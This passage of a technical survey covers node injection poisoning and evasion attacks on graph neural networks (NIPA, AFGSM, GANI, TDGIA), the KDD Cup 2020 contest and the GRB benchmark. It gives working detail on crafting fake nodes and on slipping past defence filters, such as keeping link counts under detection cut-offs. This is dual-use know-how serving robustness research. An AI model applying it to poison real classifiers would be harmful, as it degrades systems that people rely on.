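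With 1% fake nodes, most of the changes are small. On Cora-ML, the Gini coefficient rises from 0.397 to 0.404 and the number of triangles from 1,558 to 1,566, but the average distance on Citeseer drops by a tenth, from 9.3 to 8.4 links. With 10% fake nodes, the Gini coefficient on Cora-ML reaches 0.463 and PubMed has 19% more triangles. In *Non-target-specific Node Injection Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, a copy of the same paper under another title, Sun, Wang and colleagues accept that the graphs become "more distinguishable" as the share of fake nodes grows. The poisoned graph is therefore least similar to the original at the budget where NIPA does the most damage.

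With 5% fake nodes, three of the five measures on PubMed match those of the clean graph to four decimal places. This is odd, because the attack added nearly 1,000 nodes and about 1,700 triangles, and the same measures changed noticeably with 2% fake nodes.

A bigger problem is that all five measures cover only links, not node features. A graph could match the original on all five and still contain hundreds of nodes with impossible feature values.

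### Why NIPA is slow

Most of NIPA's computation comes from the reward. The algorithm computes a reward after adding each link, and the reward formula requires a classifier trained on the current graph. With 10% fake nodes, the budget is about 1,600 links on Cora-ML and 8,900 on PubMed. Each complete attack therefore requires that many training runs, and the agent needs many attacks to learn from.

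If NIPA practises on 100 attacks and each training run of the classifier takes one second, practice takes about 44 hours on Cora-ML and more than ten days on PubMed. An attacker could save time by updating the previous classifier for a few steps instead of training a new one, but the rewards would be less accurate.

Zou and colleagues left NIPA out of their experiments with TDGIA because it does not scale to graphs as large as theirs, which have between 169,343 and 659,574 nodes. They tested evasion, so an adapted NIPA could have kept its classifier fixed and avoided all the retraining, but it would still have needed a lot of computation. Their budget of 500 fake nodes with up to 100 links each allows 50,000 links, and $Q^{(2)}$ scores every node in the graph before NIPA adds each link. On the largest graph, that is about 33 billion scores for a single practice attack.

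## How does AFGSM make a poisoning attack cheap to compute?

AFGSM (approximate fast gradient sign method) avoids nearly all of the training that makes NIPA slow. It attacks one target node at a time. Wang and colleagues replace the GCN with a linear surrogate model, which lets them compute each fake node's features and links with a short formula. In the basic version, the attacker trains this surrogate only once, on the clean graph.

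### Four simplifications

The attacker wants to shrink the target's margin, which is the score of its true class minus the score of the closest rival class. For a target $v$ with true class $y$, the problem is

$$\min_{G' \in \Phi(G)} \Big( Z'_{v,y} - \max_{c \neq y} Z'_{v,c} \Big), \qquad Z' = M_{\theta(G')}(G').$$

Here $Z'_{v,c}$ is the target's score for class $c$ after the owner trains on the altered graph. A negative margin means a misclassified target. As in any poisoning problem, the parameters $\theta(G')$ change with every graph the attacker considers. Wang and colleagues make the problem manageable in four steps:

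1. Remove the nonlinear function between the GCN's two layers. The model becomes $Z = \hat A^2 X W$, where $\hat A = \tilde D^{-1/2}\tilde A\tilde D^{-1/2}$ and $W$ holds one weight for each feature and class.
2. Train this linear model on the clean graph and keep $W$ fixed during the attack.
3. Inject the fake nodes one by one, with the number of links for each decided in advance.
4. While placing a fake node, treat the degrees of the existing nodes as unchanged.

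An evasion attacker would also work with fixed weights. Wang and colleagues designed AFGSM for poisoning, but Ju and colleagues list it as an evasion attack.

### Choosing the features

Take one rival class $c$. Each feature $k$ has a weight $w_k = W_{k,y} - W_{k,c}$, which is positive if the feature counts towards the true class and negative if it counts towards the rival. Let $s_i$ be the sum of these weights over the features that node $i$ has. In the linear model, the target's margin over class $c$ is

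$$\sum_i [\hat A^2]_{vi}\, s_i.$$

This is a weighted sum over the nodes within two links of the target, and all the weights $[\hat A^2]_{vi}$ in that range are positive. A fake node $u$ in the same range adds its own term, so the attacker wants $s_u$ to be as low as possible. AFGSM assumes that features are either 0 or 1, so the best choice is to set every feature with a negative $w_k$ to 1 and the rest to 0.

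For the linear model, with $W$ and the rival class fixed, this step is exact. Treating degrees as unchanged affects the size of a positive multiplier but not which features help. Which features help also doesn't depend on the fake node's links, so the attacker computes them once.

Two rules then limit the features. A fake node must have as many active features as the average genuine node, and it can't combine two features that never occur together in a genuine node. AFGSM randomly samples features that help the attack and satisfy both rules. It doesn't search for the most harmful sample, so the final features are usually not optimal. The rule about pairs is fairly weak, because it allows three words that never all appear in the same paper, as long as each pair appears together in some paper.

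### Choosing the links

Squaring $\hat A$ adds up paths of two steps. If the fake node $u$ links to an existing node $i$, this can create two new paths that matter to the target:

- If the fake node also links to the target, node $i$'s features reach the target through the fake node.
- If node $i$ is a neighbour of the target, the fake node's features reach the target through node $i$.

Multiplying the weights along each path gives the change in the margin from linking to node $i$:

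$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_u \tilde d_v}}\left(a\,\frac{s_i}{\sqrt{\tilde d_u \tilde d_i}} + A_{vi}\,\frac{s_u}{\tilde d_i}\right).$$

Here $a$ is 1 if the fake node links directly to the target and 0 otherwise, and $A_{vi}$ is 1 if node $i$ is a neighbour of the target. The number of links is fixed in advance, so $\tilde d_u$ is known. With existing degrees held constant, the effects of separate links add up, so the attacker doesn't need to try combinations. The attacker computes $\Delta_i$ for every node and links the fake node to those with the lowest values until the links run out.

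Suppose a fake node has $s_u = -3$ and two links, one of which goes to the target. The other could go to a neighbour of the target with $s_i = 3$, or to a distant paper from the rival class with $s_i = -3$. Both candidates have three links, so $\tilde d_i = 4$, while $\tilde d_u = 3$. Ignoring a shared factor, the neighbour scores $3/\sqrt{12} - 3/4 \approx 0.12$ and the distant paper scores $-3/\sqrt{12} \approx -0.87$. The link should go to the distant paper, which has the lower score. The fake node then passes both its own features and those of a genuine paper to the target.

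This is a direct attack. In an indirect attack, the fake node can't link to the target. Wang and colleagues give the example of Facebook users who refuse friend requests from people with whom they share no friends. In this case $a = 0$, so only the target's neighbours have nonzero scores. Since $s_u$ is the same for all of them, the attacker picks those with the fewest links. Indirect attacks still worked in their experiments, but much less well than direct ones.

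### How good is the degree approximation?

AFGSM treats the existing degrees as fixed when it adds a node. This approximation is worst when the fake node links to nodes with few links, which are also the easiest targets. Wang and colleagues argue that one new node barely changes the existing degrees in a large graph, but the error depends on how many links the fake node's neighbours have, not on the size of the graph. The errors don't build up, because AFGSM updates the adjacency matrix after each injection.

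Tao and colleagues adapted AFGSM to evasion with one fake node and one link, and found it was the strongest of the earlier attacks. Their own attack, which uses a trained network to choose links and features, outperformed it against a GCN on Citeseer. They attribute the difference to information that AFGSM's approximation misses.

### Computing time

For comparison, Wang and colleagues adapted the modification attacks Nettack, FGSM and Meta-attack to node injection. FGSM (fast gradient sign method) computes the gradient for every possible link and changes the link with the largest gradient. Meta-attack, developed by Zügner and Günnemann, follows gradients back through training.

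| Attack | Time complexity |
|---|---|
| AFGSM | $O(N_I(N + fF))$ |
| Nettack | $O(\Delta N_I(Nk + fF))$ |
| FGSM | $O(\Delta(N^2 + N_I fF))$ |
| Meta-attack | $O(\Delta(TN^2 + N_I fF))$ |

The graph has $N$ nodes and $F$ possible features, and each fake node has $f$ active ones. The attacker adds $N_I$ nodes and $\Delta$ links. There are $k$ nodes within two links of the target, and training takes $T$ steps. If a graph grows from 1,000 to 15,000 nodes, $N$ increases 15-fold and $N^2$ increases 225-fold.

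Wang and colleagues timed both attacks on parts of the DBLP citation graph with 1,000 to 15,000 nodes. AFGSM's running time stayed roughly constant across these sizes. Meta-attack took up to about 3,000 times as long and could not handle more than 13,000 nodes. The formula for AFGSM's running time leaves out surrogate training, which Wang and colleagues expect to be the main bottleneck on very large graphs.

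### Results after retraining

The experiments used 50 targets per graph, chosen from the nodes that the model classified correctly before the attack. Ten had the largest margins, ten had the smallest, and the other thirty were picked at random. On four of the graphs, the attacker could add 10 unlabelled fake nodes and 20 links for each target. This is generous, since the average node in Cora has only about four links. On Reddit, a graph of 149,177 posts, the budget grew with the target's degree, and the attacker optimised only the links.

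Wang and colleagues retrained the model five times after each attack, so all these figures measure poisoning. The table gives a GCN's accuracy on the targets, in per cent. A dash means they report no result.

| | Citeseer | Cora | DBLP | PubMed | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89.2 | 92.8 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 86.0 |
| Random injection | 77.2 | 86.8 | 71.2 | 84.8 | 86.0 |
| Nettack | 24.8 | 32.4 | 26.8 | 15.2 | – |
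| Meta-attack | 10.4 | 18.8 | – | – | – |
| FGSM | 15.6 | 25.6 | 26.0 | 12.0 | – |
| AFGSM | 22.4 | 30.4 | 25.2 | 15.6 | 57.2 |
| AFGSM-ada | 10.4 | 21.2 | 21.6 | 13.6 | – |

AFGSM did about as much damage as Nettack. AFGSM-ada is a slower version that retrains the surrogate before each injection, so its weights reflect the fake nodes already in the graph. AFGSM-ada matched Meta-attack on Citeseer and came within 2.4 points of it on Cora.

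FGSM computes the gradient without AFGSM's approximation, so comparing the two gives a rough idea of how much the approximation weakens the attack. Compared with FGSM, AFGSM left accuracy 6.8 points higher on Citeseer, 4.8 on Cora and 3.6 on PubMed, but 0.8 points lower on DBLP. Citeseer has the fewest links per node, followed by Cora, PubMed and DBLP, so the approximation weakened the attack less on graphs with more links per node, which fits the argument about degrees. The effect doesn't fall steadily with graph size, since PubMed is larger than DBLP. Four graphs with 50 targets each are too few to be sure.

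Accuracy on DBLP fell by 17 points under the random baseline, which is puzzling. Wang and colleagues describe this baseline as linking fake nodes to existing nodes at random, and 20 such links among 16,766 nodes would almost never touch the target or its neighbours.

The attack transferred less well to other models. On Cora, it reduced the accuracy of a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, from 78.8% to 40.4%. The accuracy of DeepWalk, which learns from random walks along the links and ignores features, fell from 84.0% to 58.0%. On Reddit, DeepWalk's accuracy fell only from 96.0% to 89.2%.

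### All at once or one by one?

AFGSM always injects fake nodes in sequence, but the other attacks can also add them all at the start. Wang and colleagues found that FGSM worked better with sequential injection, which lowered the GCN's accuracy on Citeseer to 15.6%, compared with 21.6% for one-time injection. Meta-attack worked better with one-time injection, which lowered accuracy on Cora to 18.8%, compared with 24.8% for sequential injection. The choice made almost no difference for Nettack.

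They hypothesise that sequential injection limits how many links each fake node can take, which keeps an attack with limited information, such as FGSM, from giving one node too many. Meta-attack uses more information and can take advantage of the freedom it has without that limit. The table above shows each attack with the order that worked better for it.

### GANI

Fang and colleagues also use a linear surrogate with fixed weights, but their attack, GANI, is untargeted. It adds fake nodes one at a time:

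1. Copy the number of links from a randomly chosen genuine node, up to twice the average.
2. Pick a class at random and give the fake node the features that are most common in that class. The number of features is the average for genuine nodes.
3. Set each feature to its average nonzero value in that class. If features are binary, this value is 1.
4. Choose the neighbours with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and mutates sets of links and keeps the better ones.

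GANI's genetic algorithm excludes nodes from the fake node's own class. It tests a link to each remaining node separately and keeps the best half of the nodes as candidates. It then evolves 40 sets of links over 100 rounds, favouring sets that make the surrogate misclassify more test nodes. Many sets tie because one fake node flips few predictions. GANI breaks ties by choosing the set that most reduces homophily, measured as the share of a node's neighbours that have its label.

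This search trains no model, but it runs the surrogate many times. With 5% fake nodes, it needs about 500,000 runs on Cora (124 nodes × 40 sets × 100 rounds) and nearly four million on PubMed. *Node Injection Attack Based on Label Propagation Against Graph Neural Network* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) left GANI out of its tests on ogbn-arxiv because the attack would have taken too long.

Fang and colleagues retrained four models after injecting 5% fake nodes. SGC, like the surrogate, is a GCN without the nonlinearity. Jaccard and SimPGCN are defences. Jaccard deletes links between nodes with dissimilar features before training, and SimPGCN also learns from a graph that connects nodes with similar features. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost.

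| | Cora | Citeseer | Cora-ML | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 6.4 | 2.6 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| SGC | 5.3 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Jaccard | 5.2 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| SimPGCN | 4.1 | 4.7 | 3.8 | 0.6 |

Jaccard gave almost no more protection than an ordinary GCN. SimPGCN lost the least accuracy on three graphs and the most on Citeseer, where it was still slightly more accurate than the others after the attack because its accuracy had been higher to begin with. GANI uses the surrogate's predicted labels by default, and with these it reduced the GCN's accuracy on Cora to 77.3%. With the true labels, which an attacker would rarely have, it reduced accuracy to 74.9%.

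AFGSM reduced it only to 82.4% in the same test, but the comparison puts AFGSM at a disadvantage. Fang and colleagues aimed each fake node at a different random target, whereas Wang and colleagues had used ten fake nodes per target.

Most of GANI's effect comes from its links. On Cora, the GCN's accuracy was 83.0% with GANI's features and random links, the same as when both were random. GANI's links with random features reduced it to 79.5%. AFGSM, by contrast, relies heavily on features, and Wang and colleagues found the attack much weaker when they optimised only the links. This is probably because AFGSM chooses features to exploit the surrogate's weights, while GANI only copies features typical of a class.

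GANI's features make the fake nodes look ordinary. An outlier detector given 5% fake nodes ranked none of them among its top suspects on any of the four graphs. But fake nodes assigned to the same class have identical features, so the 124 fakes on Cora share seven feature vectors, or about 18 copies of each. A defender could search for duplicates, though Fang and colleagues mention that an attacker could add some randomness.

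### What each attack does about retraining

| Attack | When it trains the surrogate | Does it account for retraining? |
|---|---|---|
| NIPA | After every link, in every practice attack | Yes, by measuring errors after training |
| AFGSM | Once, on the clean graph | No |
| AFGSM-ada | Before each fake node | Only for fake nodes already added |
| GANI | Once, on the clean graph | No |

Sun and colleagues keep the inner training problem in NIPA, which adds computation at every step. AFGSM and GANI drop it, so their success depends on the damage surviving when the owner retrains the model. *Structure Aware Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes a more recent untargeted attack that needs no surrogate model and is planned using the graph's structure.

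Training the surrogate again, as AFGSM-ada does, reduced accuracy on Citeseer from 22.4% to 10.4%. This seems to show that ignoring retraining weakens the attack, but the improvement may also come from variation between training runs. Each run gives slightly different weights, so AFGSM-ada's ten fake nodes don't all exploit the quirks of a single run. Zhu and colleagues average the weights from 20 training runs in their attack, LPGIA, to reduce this kind of overfitting. Training the surrogate again on the clean graph before each injection would separate the two explanations, but Wang and colleagues report no such test.

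Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of retraining more directly by scoring AFGSM, GANI and LPGIA on both fixed and retrained versions of five models, two of them defences. Each attack used 5% fake nodes. For GANI, average accuracy differed by less than 0.2 points between fixed and retrained models on all four graphs. AFGSM, again adapted to untargeted attacks, lost about a quarter of its effect on Cora when the models were retrained, but became slightly stronger on Cora-ML and PubMed.

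LPGIA did the most damage in both settings, but retraining also weakened it more. On Cora-ML, it reduced average accuracy from 85.5% to 73.3% with fixed models and to 76.4% with retrained ones. Zhu and colleagues had expected retraining to weaken LPGIA, because it picks features that exploit the surrogate's weights, and retraining on the attacked graph changes the target model's weights.

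## What rules did KDD Cup 2020 and the Graph Robustness Benchmark set?

NIPA, AFGSM and GANI were each tested with their own budget, targets and victim models, so their published results are hard to compare. Two projects set common rules for evasion attacks. In 2020, the data-mining competition KDD Cup had a track in which hundreds of teams attacked and defended the same citation graph. A year later, Zheng and colleagues released the Graph Robustness Benchmark (GRB), which changes what the defender sees during training.

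### The contest's task

The KDD Cup 2020 graph has 659,574 papers, 2,878,577 citation links and 18 classes. Each paper has 100 features, computed from the words of its title. The rules appear in *GIAAD*, a version of the contest data that THUDM, a Tsinghua University group, released afterwards. Competitors received the class labels of 609,574 papers. The other 50,000 were the targets, and their labels stayed secret.

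An attacker could add up to 500 fake papers, each with up to 100 links to genuine papers or other fakes. No feature of a fake paper could exceed 2 in absolute value, which was a loose limit because genuine values range from −1.74 to 1.63, according to Zou and colleagues. The limit on links was tighter. It allowed at most 50,000 links to genuine papers, or one per target, when the average paper in the graph already had nearly nine links.

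The rules did not limit how many fake nodes could link to the same target. Gosch and colleagues criticise similar budgets in work on attacks that change links. On Cora-ML, a budget of 5% of the links allows 798 changes, while the average node has 5.68 links, so an attacker could completely rewire many nodes. They also limit the number of changes at each node. The lack of such a limit probably mattered less in the contest, because an attacker who wanted to lower accuracy across 50,000 targets had little reason to concentrate links on one of them.

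Attackers had the graph and the released labels, but no access to the models they were attacking. Each attack consisted of two files, one with the injected nodes' links and one with their features. Each defence was a trained model with fixed parameters, so testing an attack on it took one run of the model and no training.

### What the teams entered

After the contest, THUDM released the 28 best attacks and the 12 defences with the highest average scores, adapted to run in a single software environment.

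In *Graph Adversarial Attacks and Defense*, Pham, Pham and Dang (2020) describe an attack and a defence they developed on the contest data. The attack links the fake nodes at random, then keeps those links fixed and adjusts their features by following gradients. It cut the accuracy of their own two-layer GCN from 60% to 30%. The defence filters and normalises the features before passing them to a GCN. When they injected their own fakes, its predictions stayed the same for 89% of the targets, but this was an easy test because they had chosen the model using data from the same attack.

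Most of the 12 released defences also filter out suspicious nodes, normalise features or sample neighbours. A filter might remove every node with more than 90 links, or with a feature above 0.4 in absolute value. Attackers wanted to use all 100 links, which made their fakes easy to find. A cut-off of 0.4 reduces the usable range of features to a fifth of what the rules allowed. In the earlier example of a model that averages neighbours, an attacker would then need about five times as many fakes to flip a target. But the filter also removes some genuine papers, because they have values above 0.4.

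Normalisation limits the effect of unusually large values. Zou and colleagues describe a plain GCN as easy to attack, but much more robust with layer normalisation, which some of the leading teams used. Leaving out two learned adjustments, layer normalisation replaces each node's hidden vector $h$ with

$$\text{LN}(h) = \frac{h - \mu}{s},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the vector's entries and $s$ is their standard deviation. The vectors (1, 3) and (10, 30) both become (−1, 1), so a fake node with values ten times as large passes on no more to the next layer. It can still dominate the sum in the first layer, which uses the raw features. For that layer, the defender has to normalise or filter the features themselves.

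With sampling, the model uses only a random selection of each node's neighbours. Suppose a target has nine genuine neighbours and one fake, and the model averages five of the ten. Half of the possible samples leave out the fake. In the other half, the fake makes up a fifth of the average instead of a tenth, so its expected weight is the same as without sampling. Sampling helps more if the defender takes many samples and puts the resulting predictions to a vote, because the fake can't affect votes from samples that leave it out.

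### From twelve accuracies to one score

Every attack produces twelve accuracies, one for each defence. Zou and colleagues combine them with weights supplied with the contest data:

$$s_{\text{weighted}} = \sum_{i=1}^{12} w_i s_i, \qquad s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots \ge s_{12}.$$

The weights, from first to last, are 0.24, 0.18, 0.12, 0.10, 0.08, 0.07, 0.06, 0.05, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. The most accurate defence under the attack gets the largest weight, and the top three get 54% of the total. An attacker needs a low score, so an attack has to work against the most resistant defences.

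For example, suppose the twelve defences classify 70%, 69%, 68% and so on down to 59% of the targets correctly when there is no attack. The weighted average is

$$0.24 \times 70 + 0.18 \times 69 + 0.12 \times 68 + \dots + 0.01 \times 59 = 67.0.$$

The table compares three hypothetical attacks on these defences. It also includes the average accuracy of the three defences that do best against each attack, which is how THUDM score attacks on the released dataset.

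| Attack | Plain average | Weighted average | Best three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5 | 67.0 | 69.0 |
| Takes 2 points off every defence | 62.5 | 65.0 | 67.0 |
| Cuts the weakest defence from 59% to 9% | 60.3 | 66.5 | 69.0 |
| Cuts the strongest defence from 70% to 20% | 60.3 | 65.6 | 68.0 |

Cutting the strongest defence's accuracy by 50 points lowers the weighted average by only 1.4 points. The weights are assigned by rank, so that defence drops to last place, where its weight is 0.01, and the others move up. If it had kept its weight of 0.24, the average would have fallen by 12 points. This scoring rewards attacks that transfer to many models, but a small change in the average can hide a large drop in one defence's accuracy.

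THUDM score defences similarly, by their average accuracy against the three attacks that reduce it most. A defence that resists 25 attacks but fails against the other three would therefore score poorly.

### What the attacks achieved

According to Zou and colleagues, most of the top attacks cut the accuracy of a plain GCN from 68.4% to below 35%. Against the 12 defences, the most damaging attack lowered the weighted average accuracy by only 3.7 points, and the median attack by about 1.1. The table shows some of the 28 attacks, under the shortened team names that Zou and colleagues use.

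| Attack | Plain average | Weighted average | Best three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5 | 68.6 | 70.0 |
| u1234 | 61.2 | 64.9 | 68.0 |
| ntt | 60.2 | 66.3 | 68.8 |
| simong | 60.0 | 66.3 | 68.6 |
| speit | 62.0 | 67.3 | 69.5 |
| msupsu | 65.5 | 68.5 | 70.0 |

The ranking of the attacks depends on the score used. The attack by simong did the most damage on the plain average, while u1234's came first on the weighted average and the best three. GRB's documentation lists SPEIT's attack as the first-place solution, but among these 28 submissions it ranks fifth on the plain average, ninth on the weighted average and 27th on the best three. SPEIT also entered one of the 12 defences, which may have helped the team win.

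The gap between 33 points on a plain GCN and 3.7 on the defences has several causes. The defences were certainly better, but the weighted average also favours whichever models survive an attack, so it would understate the damage even if some defences failed badly. THUDM also picked the 12 defences because they had scored well against various attacks, so the test left out defences that had done poorly.

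The attackers also knew little or nothing about the defences they faced. Judging by the names, the three attacks with the lowest weighted averages seem to come from teams that also have a defence among the 12, so each team would have known one of the models. That knowledge helped little under this scoring, because an attack that ruins only one defence barely changes the average.

Better information about the defences helped much more. After the contest, Zou and colleagues knew that many of the defences removed nodes with close to 100 links, so they gave each of their fake nodes at most 88. Their attack, TDGIA, did more than twice as much damage as the best contest entry, though its method also differed in other ways.

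### Why not delete every new node?

KDD Cup 2020 used a transductive evasion setting, so a defender could store a list of the 659,574 genuine papers and delete every other node before making predictions.

With this filter, a plain GCN would keep its accuracy of 68.4% against any injection, slightly above the 68.0% that the three best defences averaged against u1234, and it would need no normalisation, sampling or special training. Average accuracy over the 12 defences fell under all 28 attacks, so at least some of them did not use the filter. The contest still could not distinguish a model that resists fake nodes from one that recognises the original ones.

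Gosch and colleagues prove that such a defence is not only robust but optimal. Let $E(f)$ be the number of targets that a model $f$ gets wrong on the clean graph, and $E_{\text{adv}}(f)$ the number it gets wrong under the worst attack within the budget. The argument is short:

1. The attacker is allowed to do nothing, so $E_{\text{adv}}(f) \ge E(f)$ for every model.
2. Let $f^*$ be the model with the fewest errors on the clean graph. By step 1, no model can have fewer than $E(f^*)$ errors under the worst attack.
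3. Add a step to $f^*$ that replaces any incoming graph with the stored clean one. The attack no longer affects the predictions, so this model makes exactly $E(f^*)$ errors under the worst attack.

No robust training method can improve on that. Gosch and colleagues wrote about changes to links, but the proof holds for any change to a graph that the defender has already seen.

They also point out that evasion on a known graph is, strictly speaking, an inductive problem in which the attacker causes all the change. The proof does not apply to ordinary inductive problems, because the aim there is to minimise the expected number of errors on genuine new nodes over all the ways the graph might grow.

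The flaw mainly affects conclusions about defences. A comparison of attacks can still be valid, provided the models don't exploit the stored graph. For example, *EvA* tests attacks that change links in both transductive and inductive settings, and its own attack beats the earlier ones in both.

### How GRB changed the rules

GRB shares several authors with TDGIA. Zheng and colleagues kept evasion and black-box access but moved to the inductive setting. In their example, a platform trains a GNN on labelled papers from earlier years, then adds a batch of new papers to the graph and classifies them with the trained model. The fake nodes are mixed in with the new papers, so a defender who deletes every new node also deletes the papers the platform needs to classify.

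A weaker version of the trick still works against injection. The defender can store the old graph and classify each new paper using only its own features and its links to old papers, ignoring all links between new papers. The attacker can't change a genuine paper's existing links, and every fake is new, so no fake can affect the prediction. Unlike the original, this version also discards genuine links between new papers. If new papers make up a tenth of the graph and link at random, each loses about a tenth of its links. In a citation graph the loss could be smaller, since new papers mostly cite older ones. A robust GNN would have to beat this method to be worth using under GRB's rules.

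GRB is black-box for both sides, so neither attackers nor defenders know in advance which method the other will use. The training data are trustworthy, though they may contain ordinary noise. Neither side saw the other's entries in KDD Cup 2020 either, but all the teams worked on the same graph under the same budget and could tune their filters to these conditions.

GRB also divides the target nodes by degree into groups that are easy, medium and hard to attack. Nodes with few links are the easiest, so an attack tested mostly on them looks stronger than it is. Ngo and colleagues found the same problem in studies that choose targets by margin and at random, as the AFGSM experiments did, because high-degree nodes can end up underrepresented. Their own tests use 50 targets, including the ten correctly classified nodes with the most links and the ten with the fewest. GRB's separate groups have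 the advantage of showing how much of an attack's success comes from the easy targets.

Budgets have to differ with the size of the graph. The contest's 500 fake nodes made up less than 0.1% of its graph but would be 18% of Cora. In the project's sample code for Cora, Zheng and colleagues set a limit of 20 fake nodes with 20 links each. Those nodes come to about 0.7% of the graph, which is still about ten times the contest's share.

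The sample code also passes all features through the arctangent function, which compresses large values, and limits the fake nodes' features to between −0.9 and 0.9. GRB's data preparation therefore includes normalisation, which contest teams had to think of for themselves, so even an undefended model gets some of its benefit.

### Are the leaderboards still maintained?

Zheng and colleagues set up public leaderboards for attacks and defences. Anyone can download the datasets, attacked graphs and trained weights, and reproduce the results with a script. Researchers can submit new methods through an online form, and the maintainers promise to verify them within a week.

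The leaderboards show little sign of still being maintained. The project's latest news item dates from November 2021. Zheng and colleagues last updated the code in November 2023, according to a repository index from December 2024, which also counted seven open issues. The software page for THUDM's *GRB* offers only version 0.1.0, the first release.

The dataset downloads have broken at least once. In April 2024, viciousAegis (2024) asked for another way to get the data (*Dataset download links giving 404 error*). A week later, Dandy5721 (2024) reported that the software's automatic download failed too (*Failed to download the dataset*), and a project member replied with a new link. The reply shows that somebody was still answering questions in 2024, but not that anyone was verifying submissions within a week.

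After a leaderboard stops taking entries, researchers can still test their methods on the same graphs with the same budgets, as long as the files remain available. But they have to run the comparisons themselves, and the old ranking can't show whether a defence withstands more recent attacks.

### What GRB leaves out

Ngo and colleagues name three omissions in GRB. It mainly covers attacks that lower accuracy across a graph, so it doesn't measure how well an attacker can change the predicted class of one chosen node. It doesn't cover poisoning. It also doesn't distinguish homophilic graphs, where linked nodes tend to share a class, from heterophilic graphs, where they tend not to. This matters for any defence that treats links between dissimilar nodes as suspicious, because many genuine links in a heterophilic graph join dissimilar nodes.

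The first two omissions exclude most of the attacks described so far. AFGSM is designed to attack one target at a time and to survive retraining, and a GRB score would measure neither. Zou and colleagues tested AFGSM against the contest's defences, but only after adapting it to fixed models and many targets.

Ngo and colleagues designed a benchmark to fill these gaps. It includes two heterophilic graphs, but its attacks do not inject nodes. Researchers comparing node injection poisoning attacks therefore still have to choose their own budgets, targets and victim models, and reproduce earlier attacks under those conditions.

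The double-blind rule keeps attackers from knowing the defence, so nobody tests attacks that target that defence's particular weakness. Ngo and colleagues cite an earlier warning that research on graphs is repeating a mistake from computer vision, where many defences looked strong until attackers designed attacks specifically against them. Their own benchmark also mostly keeps to the blind setting, because they say real attackers and defenders rarely know each other's methods.

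## How does TDGIA attack models that stay fixed?

TDGIA (topological defective graph injection attack) is an evasion attack on many targets at once. Zou and colleagues designed it for the KDD Cup 2020 setting. The attacker trains a surrogate GCN, uses it to choose which targets the fake nodes link to, and then optimises the fake nodes' features.

Choosing links and features separately makes the attack practical on large graphs, but the attacker picks the links without knowing what features will pass through them. Lan and Yuan warn that splitting the two decisions can weaken the coordination between them, though they are discussing attacks that choose the features first.

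### Scoring the targets

In a single GNN layer, a target $v$ receives a weighted sum of its neighbours' features. If $w_u$ is the weight of neighbour $u$ and the attacker adds a set $I_v$ of fake neighbours, the sum changes by

$$\Delta f_v = \sum_{u \in N(v)} \Delta w_u\, x_u + \sum_{u \in I_v} w_u\, x_u.$$

The first part is the weight that genuine neighbours lose, and the second is what the fake nodes contribute. The attacker has not yet chosen the fake nodes' features $x_u$, but the budget limits their size. A fake node's maximum contribution is therefore proportional to its weight, so the attacker looks for targets where that weight is large.

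The weight depends on the type of GNN. If each fake node has $d$ links, Zou and colleagues take its weight to be $1/\sqrt{\deg(v)\,d}$ in a GCN and $1/\deg(v)$ in a model that averages its neighbours. An attacker who can't see the target model doesn't know which rule applies, and TDGIA's score combines them:

$$\lambda_v = \frac{k_1}{\sqrt{\deg(v)\,d}} + \frac{k_2}{\deg(v)}.$$

Zou and colleagues set $k_1 = 0.9$ and $k_2 = 0.1$. With a limit of 100 links per fake node, the score becomes $0.09/\sqrt{\deg(v)} + 0.1/\deg(v)$. A target with one link scores 0.09 + 0.1 = 0.19, while a target with 100 links scores 0.009 + 0.001 = 0.01.

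Both terms fall as the degree rises, so any positive $k_1$ and $k_2$ would rank the targets in the same order, from lowest degree to highest. The constants matter only when the attacker combines this score with other information.

The score only roughly matches the real weights, because it leaves out self-links and the new link. In a GCN, a fake node with 100 links has a weight of about 0.057 at a target that previously had one link, whereas the formula gives 0.1. At a target with 100 links, the two figures are almost the same. The formula therefore exaggerates the difference between low-degree and high-degree targets but ranks them correctly.

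Zou and colleagues extend the argument to GNNs with several layers by assuming that an injection changes the weights only slightly. This assumption is weakest at low-degree nodes, which the attack selects. Lan and Yuan call TDGIA's link rule a heuristic, which seems fair.

### Confidence and batches

The attacker next adjusts each score using the surrogate's predictions. The true classes of the targets are secret, so the attacker treats the surrogate's predictions on the clean graph as the correct labels. If $p_v$ is the probability that the surrogate currently gives to that label, the final score is

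$$\mu_v = (\alpha p_v + 1 - \alpha)\,\lambda_v, \qquad \alpha = 0.33.$$

The multiplier runs from 0.67 to 1, so confidence can change a score by a factor of about 1.5 at most. These hypothetical targets show how much difference this makes:

| Links | Surrogate's probability | $\lambda_v$ | $\mu_v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.190 | 0.134 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.114 | 0.080 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.085 | 0.084 |
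| 100 | 0.95 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

The target with three links ranks above the one with two because the surrogate already gives the two-link target's label a probability close to zero. A target with one link always ranks above a target with two, whatever the probabilities.

TDGIA injects the fake nodes in five batches, each with 20% of the total. For each batch, the attacker:

1. runs the surrogate on the current graph and scores every target;
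2. links the new fake nodes to the targets with the highest scores, giving each of these targets one new link;
3. optimises the new nodes' features and adds them to the graph.

No target can receive more than five new links in total. On the KDD Cup graph, a batch of 100 fake nodes with 88 links each reaches 8,800 of the 50,000 targets. If the first batch changes a target's predicted class, the target's $p_v$ falls, which lowers its score for the next batch. The version of TDGIA in the GRB benchmark software also counts the new link towards the target's degree, which lowers the score further.

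GRB's version also reverses the weights that Zou and colleagues describe, giving 0.9 to the $1/\deg(v)$ term and 0.1 to the square-root term, and it adds one to every degree. As a result, a target with four links scores about twice as high as a target with nine, compared with 1.7 times under the published formula. Both versions favour targets with fewer links, but the surrogate's confidence has less influence on the ranking in GRB's.

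The surrogate's labels are another source of error. A plain GCN classifies only 68% of the KDD Cup targets correctly, so perhaps a third of the labels are wrong. For those targets, the attack pushes the model away from a wrong class, which could correct its prediction.

### Why the ordinary loss is a poor guide

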